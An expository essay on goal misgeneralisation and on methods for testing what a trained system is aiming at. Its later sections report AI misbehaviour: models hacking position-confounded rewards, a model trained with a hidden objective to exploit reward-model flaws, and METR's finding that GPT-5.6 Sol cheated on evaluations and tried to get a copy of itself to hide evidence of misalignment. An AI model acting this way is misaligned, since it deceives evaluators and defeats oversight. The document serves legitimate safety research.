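Sometimes the code does not even determine which behaviour is correct in the new case. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A rule that rewards reaching yellow lines does not apply to either object. Langosco and colleagues rightly say that this is goal misgeneralisation if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines. If the designers meant it to collect yellow things, it did well.

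Other cases provide more conclusive evidence than CoinRun does. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good way to open chests. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes even chased the key icons that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

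In the keys-and-chests experiment, each reward came when the agent opened a chest, so the training record showed that the code rewarded opening chests and not collecting keys. The agent still learned to collect too many keys, because doing so had reduced its reward very little during training. Underspecified rewards are therefore not the only source of goal misgeneralisation. A wrong goal can also survive training because pursuing it rarely reduced the reward much.

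### Misgeneralisation and badly written objectives

The left-hand column of the four-verdict table separates two problems that people often confuse. If the code rewards reaching the end and the designers wanted the coin, they wrote a bad objective, and an agent that runs to the right scores well on it. If the code rewards getting the coin, the same agent scores badly on a good objective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where an agent does poorly on the training reward once the situation changes, from reward misspecification, where unintended behaviour scores highly. Reward hacking usually belongs with misspecification.

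The top right-hand cell shows a gap in their definition. The agent there acts competently but earns little reward, so the definition technically counts this as goal misgeneralisation, even though the designers got what they wanted. This case is probably rare, and a definition that mentioned the designers' wishes separately from the code would exclude it.

To tell the two problems apart in practice, we need to know what the training rewarded, and that can be hard to find out. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. One explanation is that hardly any training questions were harmful, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" earned the same ratings. That would be goal misgeneralisation.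 But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the training rewarded what the model did. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues rightly left the case open.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the two problems can also occur together. Designers may write an objective that leaves out part of what they want, and the system may then fail to pursue even that objective in new situations.

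### Is "misgeneralisation" the wrong word?

Nate Soares thinks goal misgeneralisation survives the objection. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, he imagines two AIs that seem to care about making people happy while they are in training. They tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles. One pursues something it thinks of as happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other had a mixture of desires for things like energy and memory, never for happiness, and these happened to produce kind behaviour in training. Once it is powerful, it spends most of the universe's resources on satisfying them.

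Soares thinks these problems need different solutions. Somebody has to make the opiate AI's concept of happiness match ours even in extreme cases, and get the AI with mixed desires to care about one particular thing in the first place. He worries that people who treat them as one problem will dismiss both as a lack of understanding that smarter AIs will overcome. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people does not count as making them happy, but an AI can know what we mean by happiness and still not care about it.

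He finds "misgeneralisation" misleading in both cases, especially for the mixed desires, because it suggests that the AI had the right concept and extended it wrongly. He compares the AI to a primate that grows clever enough to invent condoms. The primate hardly had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness and was not pursuing it, so it is not misapplying that concept. This criticism targets the same claim as the retrofitting objection, that training had already given the system the goal it supposedly lost.

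Steven Byrnes replied that Soares takes generalising to be something the AI does internally. Byrnes uses the word to mean that a system is updated in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis" expresses the programmer's judgement, not the AI's. A programmer who expects her software to do X and sees it do Y says it did the wrong thing, meaning that it departed from her plan.

The best reply to the retrofitting objection appeals to the programmer's plan, which she had before she saw the result. The reply also covers wishes formed after training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life when she always met friends in restaurants. During a pandemic she asks it to set up a video call, and it tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead. Alice could not have had this wish when she trained the assistant, but she states it before the assistant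 responds, and she would have wanted the same thing whatever it did.

But there may be no plan that covers the new case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising AI systems, notes that human preferences are vague and leave many edge cases implicit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks what it means for a mouse in a maze to have the goal of eating the cheese. Would any cheese do? Must the mouse eat it now, or may it claim it and eat it later? If the goal is to obtain cheese, would legal ownership be enough? Like the fish farmer, the mouse's trainer may have no answers, and any she gives after seeing what the mouse does are open to the retrofitting objection.

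Byrnes's reply also doesn't help with the primate, since natural selection has no programmer. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the general phenomenon with people's concern for food and love rather than for the number of their descendants. Their definition doesn't cover this example unless someone first argues that genetic fitness serves as the intended objective.

Another commenter found "misgeneralisation" unhelpful even in Byrnes's sense, because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalise. The commenter proposed "malgeneralisation" for an outcome that the programmer merely dislikes, but then worried that people would read it as short for "malicious generalisation". Byrnes was open to alternatives but not convinced by this one. The new word would avoid suggesting that the training determined a right answer. But when software doesn't follow its programmer's specification,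 the problem is more than her dislike of the outcome, and the new word would lose that distinction.

A third commenter defended the term by saying that it refers to the behavioural goal, the goal people ascribe to a system to describe what it does. In training, we could describe the CoinRun agent as getting the coin or as going right, and the moved coin shows that "getting the coin" does not always describe it. The commenter compared this with a program that seems to recognise huskies until somebody shows it a husky without snow. The defence avoids speculating about what is in the network, but it does not explain why we should say the goal misgeneralised. "Going right" described the training behaviour equally well, and it generalised perfectly. We need the programmer's intention again to pick the coin as the goal that failed.

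A commenter who had worked on the CoinRun paper replied to the objection by quoting the paper's definition and calling it "flawed in many ways". He said an agent's inner goal might concern a world beyond the game, which the game's reward function cannot score. He also thought it "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution", but he knew of no less flawed definition.

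How sketchy it is to extend an objective function to new situations depends on the function. The CoinRun code can score a level with a moved coin without any changes. But another commenter pointed out that a language model's first task, predicting the next word of a human-written text, is undefined when there is no such text. A claim that a chatbot misgeneralised from that task therefore needs some other standard.

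The commenter from the CoinRun paper also disagreed with Soares about the opiate AI. He called the case misspecification, because an AI rewarded in training for making people happy still does well on the training objective if it makes them happy in a horrible way. Another reader objected that it matters whether people in cells, full of opiates, are in fact happy. That seems right, except that the test should be whether the reward code would score them as happy. Soares's story doesn't include the code, so we cannot say which problem the opiate AI has.

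### Training on levels that separate the goals

If two goals agree in training, the natural remedy is to train on cases where they disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such cases are needed and how to find them. It uses two reward functions, a true goal and a proxy goal, each of which gives scores in every possible level. In one of the paper's games, a mouse usually finds the cheese in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is distinguishing if a mouse can get the highest possible score on the proxy goal while getting less than the highest possible score on the true goal.

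In ordinary training, the objective is to maximise the average reward over the training levels. Suppose that the best possible score in each level is 1, and that 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average is at least 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it may stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at this one. The mouse will then do badly in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

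Their alternative uses regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the true goal in a level. One part of the program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those, so training reduces the worst regret rather than the average. A tolerance of 0.02 now rules out the corner-seeking mouse, because the program can place the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse's regret may be close to 1. They prove that if a policy's worst regret is within the tolerance, its average regret on any mixture of the same levels is too.

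In experiments with the corner game and a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training went wrong unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The methods that searched for high regret all succeeded in the corner game at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. They failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find, and in Keys and Chests one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. If none of the training levels were distinguishing, a method could succeed only by editing levels to create some that were.

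This method answers the retrofitting objection better than any definition could, because it turns new cases into training cases. Once the code has rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese all over the maze, and not for reaching empty corners, "they trained it to go to the corner" no longer fits the record. However, the method needs a reward function that is right in the new levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they assume one. If somebody had written code that rewarded reaching the corner, the search for high regret would have produced a mouse that went to the corner even more reliably. The method makes a system follow the written objective in unfamiliar cases, but the designers still have to write an objective that matches what they want.

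The ACE agent from the *CoinRun* follow-up learned to get the coin. It trained on the usual levels, then kept learning in levels with moved coins, where it received no information about reward. Both goals fitted every reward it had ever received, so something other than the rewards must have favoured the coin. It may be useful to build such a preference into a learning method, but the preference is an assumption about what designers are likely to want.

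### Language models

An early example needed no training run. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. Each example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher went on to ask suitable questions about expressions with one unknown or three, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it typically asked for the value of 6. The worked examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before you answer". But Shah and colleagues had also written in the prompt that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values, so nobody had to reconstruct their intention afterwards.

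*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to pursue the answer's position instead of its content. The bystander could say that the researchers trained the models to choose A, and the training record would support this. But the intended goal has firmer support here than in the game, because a factual question has a correct answer whoever does the training, whereas nothing about a coin makes it the right thing to collect. We still rely on the designers' intention to establish that they wanted correct answers, but after that we don't have to ask them about each new question.

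The connection between the training and the standard used to judge the model is looser in emergent misalignment, where training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralisation as a case of models generalising in unintended ways. A model that learns from such examples and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects has not missed a goal in its training data, because the data contained nothing better. People call it misaligned by a general standard of decent behaviour. That standard is not retrofitted, since people already held it before the experiment, but it comes from outside the training, so it would be a mistake to say that the training run missed its goal.

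*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out long tasks on their own, defines goal misgeneralisation as achieving the intended objective in training but pursuing a different one after release. It warns that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One common safeguard is to have a second model grade each step of the reasoning, but every step can be sound even when the objective is wrong. According to the survey, the evidence for step-by-step grading comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check steps one at a time, and does not show that grading would catch a system pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

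### Predicting the goal instead of judging it

Researchers can also ask which goal a given course of training will produce, without judging whether that goal is the wrong one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve trained on one object and the rest on two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

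Training gave the agents no rule for choosing between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices fitted a simple ranking. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second object, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new, so the order of training could change what an agent ended up seeking.

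From these patterns they built a model with only a few adjustable parameters, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It works well in their mazes, even for kinds of training history they had not used to build it. The model doesn't need an intended goal, so the retrofitting objection doesn't apply to it. An engineer with a goal in mind could use such predictions to see in advance whether her training is likely to produce an agent that prefers something else.

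The predictions do not yet extend far beyond the mazes in which Brown and Young tested them. Their agents mostly followed shape, but the mouse that had learned to seek a yellow line followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Researchers know that a network will learn one of the goals that fit its training, but they have no general rule for predicting which one.

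## How can a claim about a search's target be tested?

Someone may correctly identify a search's target after the search has ended, just as a detective identifies the culprit after the crime. But the claim needs support beyond the outcome that suggested it. One check is to subtract the information that went into naming the target from the support the outcome seems to give, and see whether any support is left. Another is to change the conditions and see whether the process still moves toward the same target.

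### What it costs to name a target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures a search's success by how few outcomes would have been as good as the actual one:

optimisation power = log₂(possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

The result is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the search hit a target half the size. Suppose a machine holds 1,024 numbered balls, each equally likely to come out if nothing steers the machine, and it releases number 640. Someone might then claim that the machine was aiming for exactly that ball, or for any multiple of 128.

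| Target | Balls that meet it | Bits of success | Bits to name the target | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly number 640 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A multiple of 128, one of four targets listed beforehand | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Picking one ball out of 1,024 takes ten binary digits, so specifying the target as "exactly number 640" accounts for all 10 bits of apparent success. Picking one target from a list of four takes only two digits.

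Description length explains why we subtract one figure from the other. You can tell a friend which ball came out by sending its number, which takes 10 bits. Naming "exactly number 640" as the target and adding that the machine hit it also takes 10 bits, so the target doesn't shorten the message. With the list, you need 2 bits for the target and 3 more for which of the eight multiples came out, for a total of 5 bits.

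Calculating the probability gives the same answer. If each of the four listed targets covers eight of the 1,024 balls, a random ball has at most a 4 × 8/1,024 chance of matching any of them, which is 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵. If the list contains "exactly number *n*" for every *n*, a random ball is certain to match one. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test several hypotheses on the same data.

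Yudkowsky's measure doesn't include this penalty, because it assumes that we already know what the process prefers. But he asks how we know, when 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that stating what a mind wants, and how good it is at getting it, should shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement's own length. He calls the difference an "epistemic profit".

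The length of a target's description depends on the language. In a language with a very short word for 640, "exactly number 640" would have a short description and "a multiple of 128" might have a long one. A theorem limits this effect for general-purpose programming languages: the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two such languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That amount hardly matters for a record of millions of outcomes, but it can easily exceed the 5 bits left in the table. Writing the list of targets before the machine runs is a better protection, since nobody can then invent a short word for the result.

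More outcomes also help. Suppose the machine releases 20 balls, replacing each one before the next, and all 20 are multiples of 128. Sending their numbers takes 200 bits, while naming the target from the list and then identifying the multiple each time takes 2 + (20 × 3) = 62 bits. Even if there were no list and describing the target took 20 bits, the total would be only 80. So a target that somebody guessed from the first ball can become a credible hypothesis if the next 19 fit it.

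A shorter description still only shows that there is a pattern. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". He thinks talk of goals is worthwhile when we can predict where a process will end up better than we can predict the steps it will take, as with a chess player much stronger than we are.

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes a default distribution, which can stand for our beliefs about what would happen if nobody acted. If the machine's balls are badly mixed and half the balls it releases are multiples of 128 anyway, releasing one counts as 1 bit instead of 7.

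The bits also don't measure whether a search missed its target. If the chip program picks the eighth-fastest of 1,024 layouts, it scores 7 bits, even though seven faster layouts were available.

Yudkowsky's readers found further limits. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin should not come up heads. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds machinery around a star to make sure it is gone. Another reader noted that 10 bits can be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 suggests that there isn't one. A test therefore has to compare how probable the outcome is if the process has the target with how probable it is if the process does not.

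### Changing the conditions

The linguist George Zipf argued in 1949 that people's economy of effort explains a regularity in how often different words occur. According to *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, Benoit Mandelbrot turned this idea into equations, and Herbert Simon then obtained similar distributions from a model of constrained random growth that involved no purpose. The essay concludes that anyone who explains something as optimisation has to show that optimisation is happening. Deriving the known result from that assumption isn't enough, because another process might also produce it.

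To separate such explanations, we need conditions in which they predict different things. For Sober's toy, we needed a small red ball. For the chip program, we could slow down the layout it keeps returning by lengthening one of its wires. The program should then return a different layout if it searches for short delays, but will return the same one if it always returns the first layout in its memory. If we write down both predictions before running it again, we can't adjust either to fit the result.

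In 2020, Alex Flint built a definition of optimisation on this idea. An optimising system, in Flint's sense, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)², a function that is zero when *x*² = 2. With a step size of 0.05, each new estimate is

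*x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

Starting from 1, the estimates run 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and so on towards 1.414. If somebody changes the stored 1.393 to 2 after the third step, the next estimate is 2 − 0.05 × 16 = 1.2, and the program approaches 1.414 through the same values as before. Most software would not recover from such a change. But −1 lies outside the basin of 1.414, so changing the estimate to −1 makes the program settle at −1.414, the other number whose square is 2.

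By contrast, if somebody nudges a ball on a billiard table while the balls are still moving, they will probably come to rest somewhere else entirely. A ball in a valley is an intermediate case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a fence across the slope will stop it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence, so the valley with the robot in it resists more kinds of disturbance. (Nagel's marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, are close relatives of Flint's.)

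Flint also asks whether a tiny change can change a system's target without making it less effective. If we alter a few cells of the robot's memory, it may carry the ball to the top of the hill instead, but no such change will make a ball roll uphill by itself. The chip program also passes this test. If we change its scoring line to measure size instead of delay, it will search just as well for small chips, which is good evidence that the line sets its target. In nature there is no scoring line to edit, so an experimenter has to change what helps organisms reproduce.

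### The bottle cap

A simpler test would be to remove the system and see what changes. On this view, something optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan objected in 2018 that such definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser of water in the bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody else designed for this purpose. Filan's own liver is a more awkward example. The test implies that it optimises his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money if it stopped working, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

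On Flint's definition, the bottle cap does not qualify, because if some of the water gets out, nothing about the cap tends to bring it back. As for the liver, Flint thinks that a person earning a living is an optimising system, but that we can't always say which part of it is doing the optimising, any more than we can say which part of a planet and its star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular network inside a larger system has a goal.

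The removal test can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan finds such cases using a device from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Suppose one pump keeps a tank full by responding to the water level, and a standby pump will take over if the first stops. Removing the first pump doesn't change the water level, even though that pump was keeping the tank full.

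Disturbing a system is therefore more informative than removing it, but Flint's definition also has problems. One reader pointed out that a metal bar that is hot at one end would meet it, because the bar tends towards an even temperature from almost any starting point and returns to it after a disturbance. Another noted that we can make any system's basin look as large as we like by adding variables to its description that the system always resets to zero. So the definition must restrict how we describe the system, just as we must choose a language before we can measure how long a target's description is.

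Retrofitting can also happen after an experiment. If the chip program responds to the lengthened wire by picking an even slower layout, someone can propose that it was searching for slow chips with short wires. This new target takes longer to describe, which counts against it, and it needs its own test.

The most important tests are often small changes to the task. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on a program that learned to play Breakout, a video game where the player knocks down a brick wall with a ball. According to a popular video, the program realised after four hours of training that tunnelling through the wall was the best technique. Marcus objected that similar programs often failed when researchers changed such games slightly, which suggests that they had learned responses to particular scenes and had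 no concept of a wall or a tunnel. Moving the coin in CoinRun is the same kind of test.

Rushing argues that some critics go too far when they conclude that behaviour is no evidence of a general ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. He puts their rule in terms of probabilities and finds that it absurdly implies that failing a test would be evidence that the system *has* the feature the theory links to the ability. Behaviour is evidence, but it is weak evidence for either a shallow habit or a deep understanding if both would have led to it.

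### Agent or device?

Researchers have tried to turn these ideas into numbers, mostly to ask whether the product of a search has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs by fixed rules, while an agent chooses actions, perhaps imperfectly, to reach a goal. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

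P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible agents and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible devices. In the general version of the theory, an explanation's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its description, so elaborate goals pay for their names automatically.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, weighted equally, so naming one took 2 bits. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

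| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a device would hardly ever have got there. So the method can support the claim that a system has a goal but is bad at pursuing it.

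However, the answer depends on which explanations the researchers allowed. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explained this path better when agents could have only a single fixed goal, but the agent explained it far better when agents could occasionally change goals. The model penalizes goal changes, so they can't explain away every wrong turn, but the researchers still had to decide whether to include agents that could change goals.

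Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. A thermostat is a borderline case even for one observer, since "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A sufficiently well-informed observer might predict a person's every movement from physics without attributing goals to them.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

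A measure by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drops the contest with devices and asks how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

MEG = average of [ln *m*(action) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of actions available and *m*(action) is the probability that a model of goal-seeking behaviour gives to the action the system in fact took. The models range from complete incompetence to perfection, and each is as random as its level of success allows. MEG uses whichever model predicts best.

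In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The best model gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese and 0.2 to a move away.
2. The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives each move a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
4. MEG is the difference, about 0.19.

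A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves perfectly once we know it does the opposite. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, but don't do so themselves.

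Any such measure has to exclude the goal of doing exactly what this mouse does, which the mouse can never miss. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by measuring only goals for things that the actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not goals for the actions themselves. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. Ruling out retrofitted goals therefore depends largely on which variables a person chooses.

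An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a goal can still be fitted to behaviour after the fact. An agent moved optimally around a grid towards a goal region, which the researchers enlarged from one square to four. As the task became easier, the true reward scored lower on their measure, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when a program searched for whichever reward best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one did. The program had picked this narrower target after seeing the agent's moves, and the measure included no penalty for that. The researchers mention penalising complicated rewards as an alternative.

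As with the frog, it is hard to tell which link in a causal chain is the goal. Suppose a mouse fetches cheese only to feed its young, and its movements affect the young only through the cheese. A theorem in the paper implies that MEG for the cheese will then be at least as high as MEG for the feeding, so the measure can't show that the cheese is only a means. This is useful for early warning of a long-term plan, because an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, but it makes the measure less useful for finding out what the agent ultimately wants.

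MEG also describes behaviour only under the conditions measured. In the original CoinRun levels, it could not distinguish seeking the coin from heading for the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help, as in Zachary Kenton and colleagues' work on discovering agents (2022). Kenton and colleagues treat an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, so they would ask whether the mouse still turns left once turning left no longer leads to cheese. Their method gives only a yes or a no, and somebody has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

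To show that a search for one thing produced something that pursues another, we need evidence about both the search's target and the product's goal. Even if we measured the product's goal perfectly, we could not infer the search's target from it alone. For a trained agent, we need to find out both what the updates strengthened and what the agent now pursues.

### A planted objective

These methods are easier to trust if they work on a system whose objective is already known. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study led by Anthropic, researchers built such a system. They taught a language model about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They then trained the model to exploit some of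 these flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. This untrained behavior is better evidence of a general objective, to please reward models, than any number of the habits they had trained directly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed.

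The researchers had fixed the right answer before the teams began, so a team could be wrong. The fourth team's failure fits the general difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour alone, though one team is a very small sample. The other teams' success may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident. The planted objective came from documents that described the flaws openly, and a team could find those documents by searching the training data, but an accidental objective might leave no such documents.

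### Three scores for the same runs

Sometimes people know exactly what a system did and still disagree about how to score the outcome. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example in June 2026 after trying to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

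GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

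| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if we count cheating as failure, 50 per cent if we discard those four attempts and 70 per cent if we count cheating as success. Discarding attempts also loses evidence, and it left METR with no data at all for several of its most informative long tasks.

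METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also reports. The 11.3-hour figure is not retrofitted, because METR had this rule before it tested the model. But a rule set in advance can still produce a poor measurement. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and the highest is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks.

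The model's parameters and attempts are the same in every row, and the figures differ only in how cheating is scored. An employer who wants working software within the rules has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone who wants to know whether the model could get past an automatic checker has reason to count it as success. Neither choice tells us what OpenAI's training was searching for, or whether it rewarded cheating. METR also thinks that the instructions in its tests may affect how often a model cheats.

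Behavioural tests become less reliable if the system can recognise them. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to detect, and would be more worried if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to behave well only when observed. METR does not think tests before release can settle the matter, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
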